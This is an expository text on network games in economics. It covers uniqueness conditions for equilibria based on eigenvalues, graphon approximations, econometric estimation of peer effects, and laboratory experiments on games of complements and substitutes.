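More links can make some players contribute more while each neighbour becomes less likely to contribute. Galeotti and colleagues show this with a game in which a player gains 1 if they or any neighbour contributes, and loses 25/64 (about 0.39) by contributing. If each neighbour contributes with probability q, a player with k links contributes when the chance that no neighbour does, (1 − q)ᵏ, is above 25/64.

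| Neighbours have | Players who act | Chance that a neighbour acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 links, equally likely | those with 1 link | 1/2 |
| 2 or 3 links, equally likely | those with 2 links, with probability ¾ | 3/8 |

In the first row, the chance that neither neighbour of a player with two links acts is only 0.25, so these players rely on others to act. In the second row that chance is (5/8)² = 25/64, which equals the cost, so they are willing to randomise. A player with two links acts more often than before because each neighbour acts less often.

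When actions are complements, both effects work in the same direction. For every equilibrium in which action rises with the number of links, a shift towards better-connected neighbours leads to another equilibrium in which every type of player does at least as much. There can still be several equilibria. If acting is worthwhile only when enough neighbours act, no one acting is still an equilibrium however many links there are.

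### What players lose sight of

The ordered predictions require no eigenvalues and no map of the network. A survey that asks people how many friends they have is enough to compare respondents. But two players with the same number of links get the same prediction, even if one connects two groups and the other sits inside one. The analysis no longer includes Bonacich centrality, the key player or the sides of a seesaw.

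Equilibrium actions can also stop rising with the number of links when players know a little more about the network. In an example by Galeotti and colleagues, players have one or two links and know how many links each neighbour has. A player gains from acting if at least one neighbour acts. In one equilibrium, two players who are linked only to each other act and everyone else does nothing, so players with two links do less than some players with one, even though actions are complements. There is still an equilibrium in which players with two links do at least as much as those with one.

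Jackson and Zenou's 2015 survey, a chapter of the *Handbook of Game Theory*, describes three ways to make network games tractable. One is to assume that players are uncertain about their partners, so that behaviour depends on expected rates of interaction rather than on the details of one network. Another is to consider only games of complements or substitutes. Under complements, an equilibrium always exists, and there is a simple method for finding the highest and lowest equilibria. The third is to use the linear-quadratic game, whose explicit solution makes it useful for empirical work. The choice between these approaches depends on what the players know when they act. Pupils in a class know their friends' friends, but someone deciding whether to get vaccinated at the start of winter doesn't know whom they will sit next to on the train.

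### Uniqueness with private information

Players may know something other than their number of links, such as their own target or part of the network. Takashi Ui's condition for Bayesian games with quadratic payoffs covers such cases. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of ½(M + Mᵀ) to exceed −1, as in Rosen's condition, but by at least some fixed margin in every state of the world that the players consider possible. The game then has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium, whatever each player knows.

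The proof follows the one for known networks, except that the difference w between two equilibria now depends on what the players have learned. Each player's equilibrium condition holds only on average over what that player does not know, so the expected value of wᵀ(I + M)w must be zero or negative. Rosen's condition rules this out unless w is zero in every state. On symmetric networks, it is enough that every network the players consider possible passes its eigenvalue test by a fixed margin.

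That requirement can be much too strict. Suppose two players each have a target of 1 and don't know whether they are linked. If they are, their actions are substitutes with δ = 2. If they knew of the link, there would be three equilibria. But if they know only that the link exists with probability 0.4, each lowers their action by just 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per unit of the other's action, and the only equilibrium has both playing 1/1.8 = 0.56. Players without private information about the links respond to the average of the possible networks, so the test applies to that average.

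### Networks as draws from a graphon

A graphon describes an average network for very large populations as a symmetric function W(x, y) with values between 0 and 1. Each player draws a type between 0 and 1 at random, and players of types x and y are linked with probability W(x, y). A constant graphon gives every pair the same chance of a link. A graphon with a few constant blocks describes communities, and one that decreases with the distance between x and y describes people along a street who are more likely to be linked to those living nearby.

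The number of neighbours grows with the population in this model, so *Graphon games* divides the neighbours' total by the number of players n. Let α = δn be the resulting strength. Under complements, the equilibrium of the limiting game solves

s(x) = 1 + α ∫ W(x, y)s(y) dy

when all targets are 1. W has eigenvalues just as a matrix does, with an integral in place of the sum over neighbours. Parise and Ozdaglar prove that the equilibrium is unique if

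κ₁ > κ₂λ_max(W)

where κ₁ is again the least own curvature and κ₂ the greatest cross-effect. With linear best replies this becomes αλ_max(W) < 1, for complements and substitutes alike.

For a graphon with K communities, the nonzero eigenvalues come from a K × K matrix whose entries are the link probabilities multiplied by the community sizes. In an example from the paper, three quarters of the players belong to one community and a quarter to another, with link probabilities of 0.8 inside a community and 0.1 between the two. The matrix is

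| | From large community | From small community |
|---|---|---|
| Large community | 0.600 | 0.025 |
| Small community | 0.075 | 0.200 |

and its largest eigenvalue is 0.605, so the limit on α is 1.65. At α = 0.8 with complements, members of the large community play 1.97 and members of the small one play 1.33.

For substitutes, the condition is a contraction test, and a condition on the smallest eigenvalue can allow larger values of α. The earlier proof for curved public goods games still works when integrals replace the sums, and it gives uniqueness for α|λ_min(W)| < 1. A constant graphon has one positive eigenvalue and no negative ones, so under substitutes its equilibrium is unique for every α. The negative eigenvalues of a random network come from chance variation and become negligible relative to n as the network grows, but those of a two-sided market do not. For the earlier market of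 buyers and sellers, the graphon's nonzero eigenvalues are 0.05 and −0.05, so both the contraction test and the smallest-eigenvalue condition require α < 20.

The example of houses along a street has an explicit solution. There W(x, y) is the smaller of x and y multiplied by one minus the larger, and λ_max(W) is 1/π². Under complements the equilibrium is

s(x) = cos(√α(x − ½))/cos(√α/2)

At α = 3, the house in the middle of the street takes an action of 1.54, and those at the ends take an action of 1. As α approaches π², about 9.87, the denominator goes to zero and the actions grow without limit. With substitutes of strength 3, the middle house's action is only 0.71.

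### How close a sampled network comes

*Graphon games* proves that the equilibria of games on sampled networks approach the equilibrium of the graphon game as the number of players n grows, provided that actions are bounded and the uniqueness condition holds. Its bound on the distance between them covers every equilibrium of the sampled game and holds with a probability that the analyst can choose. If W changes smoothly, the typical gap between a player's action and the graphon's prediction is at most of order √(log n/n), so quadrupling the number of players roughly halves the bound.

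With separate communities, the bound is of order (log n/n)^¼, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many players. The rate is slower because the proof matches players to types by rank. Community sizes in a sample differ from their expected sizes, so this matching compares some players near a border with the wrong community. In both cases the bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − αλ_max(W)), so as αλ_max(W) approaches 1, keeping the same bound requires a much larger population.

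The same equilibrium also describes players who don't see the sampled network. Each player knows the graphon and their own type, but not the links or anyone else's type. If best replies are linear, the Bayesian equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the graphon game, for any number of players n. This is because the expected influence of others on a player of type x is the integral in the equation above, and a linear best reply depends only on this expectation. If neighbours' actions enter payoffs nonlinearly, the match is only approximate, and a player's possible gain from deviating shrinks at the rate √(log n/n).

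The earlier example, in which players have either one link or three, fits this framework. If the chance of a link is proportional to the product of the two players' expected numbers of links, the graphon has a single nonzero eigenvalue. That eigenvalue times n equals the average number of links a neighbour has, which is 2.5 in the example. There are no negative eigenvalues to sustain a seesaw.

A planner can also use the graphon to allocate subsidies. In an example with four equal communities, complements and α = 4, an equal subsidy to everyone raises average welfare by about 50 per cent. Spending the same budget along the leading eigenvector of the actual network raises it by almost 75 per cent. In large populations, using the graphon's leading eigenfunction instead raises welfare by about as much, and the planner needs to know only each player's community.

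Less is certain when the graphon game has several equilibria. El Kaissi (2026), in *Strategic Repayment on Graphons*, studies banks that can withhold payments they could afford to make. A bank that misses a pound of receipts may cut its own early payments by more than a pound, because it also wants a larger reserve. El Kaissi proves that large sampled networks have an exact equilibrium close to a given equilibrium of the graphon game if the banks that pay nothing or everything do so by a clear margin and the linear equations for the other banks have an invertible matrix. Earlier work by Rokade and Parise guaranteed only approximate equilibria in such cases.

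Each bank's total debts and claims are not always enough to determine how much is repaid early, which can also depend on who owes whom. In a four-bank example by El Kaissi, early repayment in the equilibrium with the least repayment ranges from 50 to 100 per cent across networks with identical totals. The totals are enough to determine whether everyone paying nothing, or everyone paying in full, is an equilibrium, because in those two cases a bank's receipts don't depend on which of its debtors pay.

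### Games that unfold over time

*Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (Neuman and Tuschmann, 2025) extends the uniqueness condition to players who choose a whole course of action over a period, subject to random shocks. Payoffs can depend on the past as well as the present. The condition is still κ₁ > κ₂λ_max(W), but κ₁ and κ₂ are now measured over entire paths of action. For a finite network, λ_max(G)/n replaces λ_max(W).

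Equilibria on the sampled networks converge to the graphon equilibrium even if the share of possible links that exist shrinks as the population grows, provided that the average number of neighbours grows faster than log n. This result assumes κ₁ > κ₂, which is stricter because λ_max(W) never exceeds 1.

Most people do not gain friends when their city grows, however, and a graphon is a poor description of a network in which everyone has five neighbours. Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, therefore let every player have a finite number of neighbours in a population that may be infinite. Players respond to their neighbours' average action. The contraction condition is

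ρ = κ₂/κ₁ < 1

where ρ is here a ratio of payoff constants, not a spectral radius. If it holds, the equilibrium is unique on every such network. For substitutes the condition can be stricter than necessary, as on the prism, where players who respond to averages have a unique equilibrium up to a strength of 1.5.

Under this condition, influence fades with distance in the network. If players start from any actions and repeatedly play best replies, each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most ρ. Information travels one link per round, so after k rounds a player's action depends only on what lies within k links, but it is within a constant multiple of ρᵏ of its equilibrium value.

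In an infinite line of players with complements of strength 0.5, the effect of a change in one player's target shrinks with distance. Raising the target by 1 raises that player's action by 1.15, and raises the action of each player one, two and three links away by 0.31, 0.08 and 0.02, respectively.

An analyst can therefore approximate one player's action using only the nearby part of the network. If no action exceeds M in size, cutting off the network k links away changes the player's equilibrium action by at most 2ρᵏM. With ρ = 0.5 and M = 1, a radius of eight links keeps the error below 0.01. With ρ = 0.9, guaranteeing the same accuracy requires a radius of 51 links, which would include everyone in most social networks.

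Neuman and Tuschmann derive a similar bound for correlations. If the players' individual shocks are independent, the covariance between two groups' actions shrinks at least as fast as ρᵏ, where k is half the distance between the groups, rounded up. They also prove that equilibria converge as networks grow if the surroundings of a randomly chosen player settle into a stable pattern. The networks need not be similar in any other way, because under the contraction condition distant links have almost no effect on a player's action.

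## Estimating the interaction and testing the predictions

To use an eigenvalue test on real people, an analyst needs a value for δ. Researchers usually get one by regressing each person's outcome on the outcomes of the people linked to them:

y_i = X_i β + b Σ_j g_ij y_j + ε_i

Here y_i might be hours of study, X_i lists person i's characteristics, β holds their effects, and ε_i is an error term for factors missing from the data. As Bramoullé and colleagues point out, this is the system of linear best replies again, with X_i β + ε_i as the target. The coefficient b equals δ if actions are complements and −δ if they are substitutes.

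Whether an estimated coefficient meets the eigenvalue condition depends on how the regression measures peers' outcomes. If it uses the sum over friends, even a small coefficient can be too large. In the Facebook sample described earlier, the largest eigenvalue is at least 45, so a coefficient of 0.03 would give a product of at least 1.35. If the regression uses the friends' average, each player's weights sum to 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 1. The product then equals the coefficient, so 0.03 easily meets the condition.

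Ordinary least squares gives the wrong b, because influence runs both ways. Suppose two linked pupils influence each other with b = 0.3 and have independent errors of equal variance. A pupil who studies more for some unobserved reason also makes the friend study more, so the estimate of the friend's influence on the pupil includes some of the pupil's influence on the friend. The estimate tends to 2b/(1 + b²) = 0.55, almost twice the true value.

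### The range of permitted coefficients

Econometricians deal with this by solving the equations for all the outcomes at once, which gives the reduced form

y = (I − bG)⁻¹(Xβ + ε)

On a symmetric network the matrix I − bG has eigenvalues 1 − bλ, so it has no inverse when b equals 1/λ for some eigenvalue λ of G. Maximum-likelihood estimators also use the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which falls to minus infinity at each of these values. They therefore usually search only the interval around zero that contains none of them:

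1/λ_min(G) < b < 1/λ_max(G)

The upper limit is the test for complements and the lower limit is the test for substitutes. Any estimate from this search will pass, whatever the data, because the researcher has assumed that feedback is weak enough for a single stable equilibrium. Passing is therefore not evidence for that assumption, but an estimate very close to either limit is a reason to doubt it.

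Invertibility alone is a much weaker requirement. For the prism, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.33, but the matrix is also invertible at b = −0.6. With targets of 1, the reduced form then gives 0.36 for everyone, which looks unremarkable. But this equilibrium is unstable, and in every stable equilibrium at least one player is inactive.

Some researchers use the simpler range |b| < 1/ρ(G), which can exclude too many values of b. For six people who are all linked to one another, it excludes every b below −0.2, although a game of substitutes satisfies its eigenvalue condition for b down to −1.

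### Outcomes that cannot fall below zero

The reduced form can predict impossible values, such as a negative number of cigarettes smoked. Bramoullé and colleagues object that applied researchers typically neglect this problem, although they know about two-way influence.

The four-player star shows how large the error can be. Let all targets be 1 and let actions be substitutes with δ = 0.8. In the only equilibrium, the centre plays 0 and each leaf plays 1. An analyst who knows the targets but ignores the floor sets 0 = 1 − 3δ for the centre and concludes that δ is 1/3. The model then fits perfectly, since the leaves' only neighbour plays 0 and their actions are consistent with any δ, but the estimate is less than half the true value. The error also changes the result of the test, because 0.33 × 1.73 = 0.58 passes and 0.8 × 1.73 = 1.39 fails.

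When the model includes the floor, the centre's zero shows only that 3δ is at least 1, so every δ from 1/3 upwards fits equally well. The analyst needs data from other networks, or from people with other targets, to narrow the range.

### A likelihood with several equilibria

The remedy that Bramoullé and colleagues propose starts by putting the floor into the regression:

y_i = max(0, X_i β − δ Σ_j g_ij y_j + ε_i)

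If δ is large, the same characteristics and errors may now be compatible with several outcomes, and the model has to say how likely each one is. The simplest rule, which they take from work by Soetevent and Kooreman, treats all equilibria as equally likely. If S*(ε) is the set of equilibria for given errors and |S*(ε)| is their number, the likelihood of the observed outcome y is

L = ∫ (1/|S*(ε)|) × 1[y is in S*(ε)] dF(ε)

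where F is the distribution of the errors. The expression in square brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. An active person's action determines that person's error exactly. An inactive person's zero only sets an upper limit on the error, so the calculation has to run over all the values below that limit.

Another rule counts only the stable equilibria. A star with three leaves has three equilibria when the centre has a target of 3.4, each leaf has a target of 1.8, and δ is 0.8. Only the centre is active in one, only the leaves are active in another, and all four players are active in the third, which is unstable. Under the first rule, each has a probability of one third. Under the second, the two stable ones have a probability of one half each. So if the data show all four players active, the second rule excludes these parameter values, but the first does not.

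Bramoullé and Kranton mention three more options. The researcher can estimate the selection rule along with the other parameters, derive it from a model of how play evolves, or use no rule and estimate only upper and lower bounds on the parameters.

The first two rules require a lot of computation. For every trial value of the parameters and every draw of the errors, the researcher has to find all the equilibria by checking every possible set of active players. With 20 people, 1,000 draws and 200 trial values, that means solving about 200 billion systems of equations. This is feasible for separate classrooms of ten pupils but not for a connected school of 2,000.

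The eigenvalue test can make most of this enumeration unnecessary, because |S*(ε)| is 1 for every draw whenever a trial value of δ passes. For complements, a cap on actions also guarantees a single equilibrium at any δ if all targets are positive. But regression errors can make some targets negative, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

### An estimate with a known answer

In a laboratory, the experimenters choose the payoffs, so we can compare an estimated coefficient with the true one. Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice*, put groups of 25 people on a network with five core members, all linked to one another, and 20 peripheral members. Each core member was also linked to four peripheral members, who had no other links. Everyone's target was 10 and δ was 0.1. Eight groups played with complements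 and eight with substitutes. Each group played 40 rounds, with positions reshuffled at random after every round.

Over the last ten rounds, the average choices were as follows.

| | Equilibrium, core | Observed, core | Equilibrium, periphery | Observed, periphery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 25 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 12.9 |
| Substitutes | 4.4 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 9.5 |

Because chance decided who was in the core, the gap between the two positions gives an estimate of δ that two-way influence does not distort. Under complements, a core member's neighbours played 4 × 21.3 + 4 × 12.9 = 136.8 in total, and a peripheral member's only neighbour played 21.3. The difference in choices divided by the difference in neighbours' totals is

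(21.3 − 12.9)/(136.8 − 21.3) = 0.07

The same calculation for substitutes gives −0.09. The network's largest eigenvalue is 4.83 and its smallest is −2.56.

| | Product with true δ | Product with estimated δ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.48 | 0.35 | one equilibrium |
| Substitutes | 0.26 | 0.22 | one equilibrium |

Both estimates lead to the right conclusion, but both are too close to zero. The regression measures how strongly people actually respond to their neighbours, and here they responded less than their payoffs warranted. If δ had been 0.25, beyond the limit of 0.21 for complements, the same proportional error would have put the estimate below the limit, and the condition would have wrongly appeared to hold.

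### Complements in the laboratory

Choi and colleagues also ran the game on a random network in which all 25 positions differed in centrality. On both networks, choices rose with centrality, but by less than the equilibrium predicts. For each extra unit of predicted action, choices rose by 0.88 units in the core–periphery network with substitutes and by 0.65 to 0.68 units in the other three conditions.

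Their explanation is that people imitated successful players in similar positions. Suppose a core member in the game of complements does slightly more than the other core members. This also raises the others' payoffs, by 0.1 times their own action for each extra unit. The others will copy the change only if the one who made it gains more than they do. Imitation in the core therefore stops where the marginal gain from one's own action equals 0.1x_C, instead of zero:

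10 − x_C + 0.4x_C + 0.4x_P = 0.1x_C

where x_C and x_P are the core and peripheral actions. Peripheral members are not linked to one another, so imitation leads them to their ordinary best reply, x_P = 10 + 0.1x_C. The solution is 21.2 for the core and 12.1 for the periphery, close to what people did.

In *Efficiency and equilibrium in network games*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2023, Gallo and Yan found averages much closer to equilibrium on networks of similar complexity. They recruited 234 people online to play 40 rounds of a game of complements, with efforts from 0 to 100 and a target of 20. Six groups played on each of the four networks. The table's third column gives the product of δ and the largest eigenvalue, and its last column gives average effort over the final ten rounds.

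| Network | Position | Product | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 9 | any | 0.20 | 25 | 29.3 |
| Wheel of 9 | hub | 0.40 | 44 | 51.0 |
| | rim | | 31 | 34.9 |
| Two clusters, 15 positions | inside a cluster | 0.44 | 38 | 39.2 |
| | link between clusters | | 28 | 29.9 |
| | edge | | 28 | 27.9 |
| Two clusters, 21 positions | inside a cluster | 0.71 | 77 | 79.0 |
| | middle of the chain between clusters | | 33 | 39.0 |
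| | edge | | 33 | 34.6 |

On the circle, people put in more effort than the equilibrium predicts. The total payoff is highest when everyone plays 33, so this extra effort could have made everybody better off. But because individual choices varied, the total payoff was about the same as in equilibrium. This cooperation was weaker on the wheel, where positions differ, and absent on the two larger networks, although the possible gains were much bigger there. In the 15-position network, full cooperation would have more than doubled the total payoff.

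Gallo and Yan conclude that play on the larger networks converged to equilibrium. Average choices did, but individual choices still varied widely. Inside the clusters of the 21-position network, the standard deviation was 24 around a mean of 79. With six groups per network, the statistical test could also fail to detect fairly large differences, such as the gap between 33 and 39 in the middle of the chain. That position and its two neighbours in the chain each have two links, and people in all three chose similar efforts. Gallo and Yan take this as evidence that players looked at their number of links rather than the whole network.

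Players had different information in the two experiments, which may explain why responses to centrality were weak in only one of them. In the online experiment, people saw only their neighbours' choices and their own points. Choi and colleagues showed everyone the choices and payoffs of all 25 players, which made imitation easy.

### Local public goods in the laboratory

For substitutes, most of the evidence comes from games in which a neighbour's contribution fully replaces one's own, so δ is 1. *Network Structure and Strategic Investments* (Rosenkranz and Weitzel, 2011; journal version 2012) reports an experiment on all six connected networks of four players. Groups often failed to coordinate, though they reached equilibria much more often than by chance. A player and their direct neighbours played consistently with an equilibrium six to seven times as often as the whole network did. When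 play settled, it was almost always at a predicted equilibrium. Payoffs were on average 12 per cent below those in the efficient equilibrium.

In *Social preferences on networks*, Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2024) made coordination easier by letting people adjust their contributions continuously. The 120 students, who took part in Utrecht in 2008, saw everyone's current contributions and payoffs. Each round stopped at a random moment between 30 and 90 seconds. The target was 12 units. The table gives the share of groups that were exactly at an equilibrium when the round stopped, and the share in which everyone was within two units of an equilibrium.

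| Network | \|λ_min\| | Exactly at an equilibrium | Within two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 1 | 41% | 79% |
| Complete, four players | 1 | 22% | 63% |
| Triangle plus one player | 1.48 | 18% | 43% |
| Complete minus one link | 1.56 | 8% | 26% |
| Line | 1.62 | 11% | 62% |
| Star | 1.73 | 16% | 34% |
| Circle | 2 | 11% | 44% |

The two networks with the smallest |λ_min| had the highest shares of exact equilibria, but this is weak evidence that the eigenvalue matters. In a complete network at δ = 1, any contributions that add up to 12 are an equilibrium. With four players contributing whole units, that makes 455 equilibria, compared with two in the star, so groups in the complete network had many more chances to reach one by accident.

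The star gives the clearest evidence on selection. All 19 groups that ended exactly at an equilibrium reached the only stable one, in which the leaves contribute and the centre does not. Stability predicts outcomes less well in the other networks. The triangle with one extra player has no stable equilibrium at δ = 1, but 21 of its 120 groups ended at an equilibrium in which the best-connected player contributed nothing. On the circle, the stable equilibria have two opposite players contributing 12 each. Only 17 per cent of groups finished within two units of one of these, while 28 per cent finished within two units of the unstable equilibrium, where everyone contributes 4.

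Rezaei and colleagues attribute the choice of equilibrium to players' concern for what others earn. In the star, a centre who dislikes earning less than the leaves will not pay for everyone, so the remaining equilibrium is the one in which the leaves pay. Among pairs without very strong concerns of this kind, those whose preferences favoured an equal split spent 40 per cent of the time after the first 30 seconds at an equal split, compared with 23 per cent for other pairs. But the researchers estimated these preferences from the same rounds, so the comparison is not an independent test.

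### Yes-or-no choices

Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, studied players who choose only whether to act. Their first experiment had 240 students in Innsbruck and three networks of five players. The first network was a line, A–B–C–D–E. The second added a link between B and D, and the third also removed the link between C and D.

In the game of substitutes, a player received 100 points if they or any neighbour acted, and lost 50 for acting themselves. Each network had at least three equilibria. When players knew the network, 88 per cent of their choices matched the equilibrium in which A, C and E act. All five players matched it in 37 per cent of cases in the first 20 rounds and in 68 per cent in the last 20. The groups passed over equilibria with only two active players, which would have raised the total payoff from 350 to 400.

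Charness and colleagues suggest that the chosen equilibrium, with three active players, is safer than one with two. If one of the three stops by mistake, usually only that player loses. With two active players, a mistake also hurts the neighbours and tempts several people to step in. The pattern was the same in every group, but the 40 participants in this condition formed only four independent groups.

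In the game of complements, a player who acted received 33 points for each active neighbour, and one who did not act received 50. In the line and the third network, the only equilibrium is for nobody to act, and 96 per cent of choices matched it. In the second network, B, C and D form a triangle and can all gain by acting together, which is the efficient outcome. They did so 74 per cent of the time.

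Uncertainty about the network made this much harder. In some groups, players knew only how many links they had and that the second network had an 80 per cent chance of being the true one. There was still an equilibrium in which everyone with two or three links acted, but only 31 per cent of players with two links and 51 per cent of those with three did so.

### Variation in the smallest eigenvalue

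Bramoullé and colleagues suggested in 2014 that experimenters should choose networks with different smallest eigenvalues. None of these experiments did so deliberately, and none compared games of substitutes above and below the threshold.

| Experiment on substitutes | δ\|λ_min\| | Why it cannot test the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenkranz and Weitzel | 1 to 2 | every network is at or above it |
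| Rezaei and colleagues | 1 to 2 | every network is at or above it |
| Choi and colleagues, core–periphery | 0.26 | well below it |
| Charness and colleagues | does not apply | with yes-or-no choices, passing does not guarantee a single equilibrium |

Comparing the prism with the six-player complete bipartite network at δ = 0.4 would test the theory directly. If the theory is right, all six players will contribute equally in the prism, while in the bipartite network one side will contribute the full target and the other side nothing.
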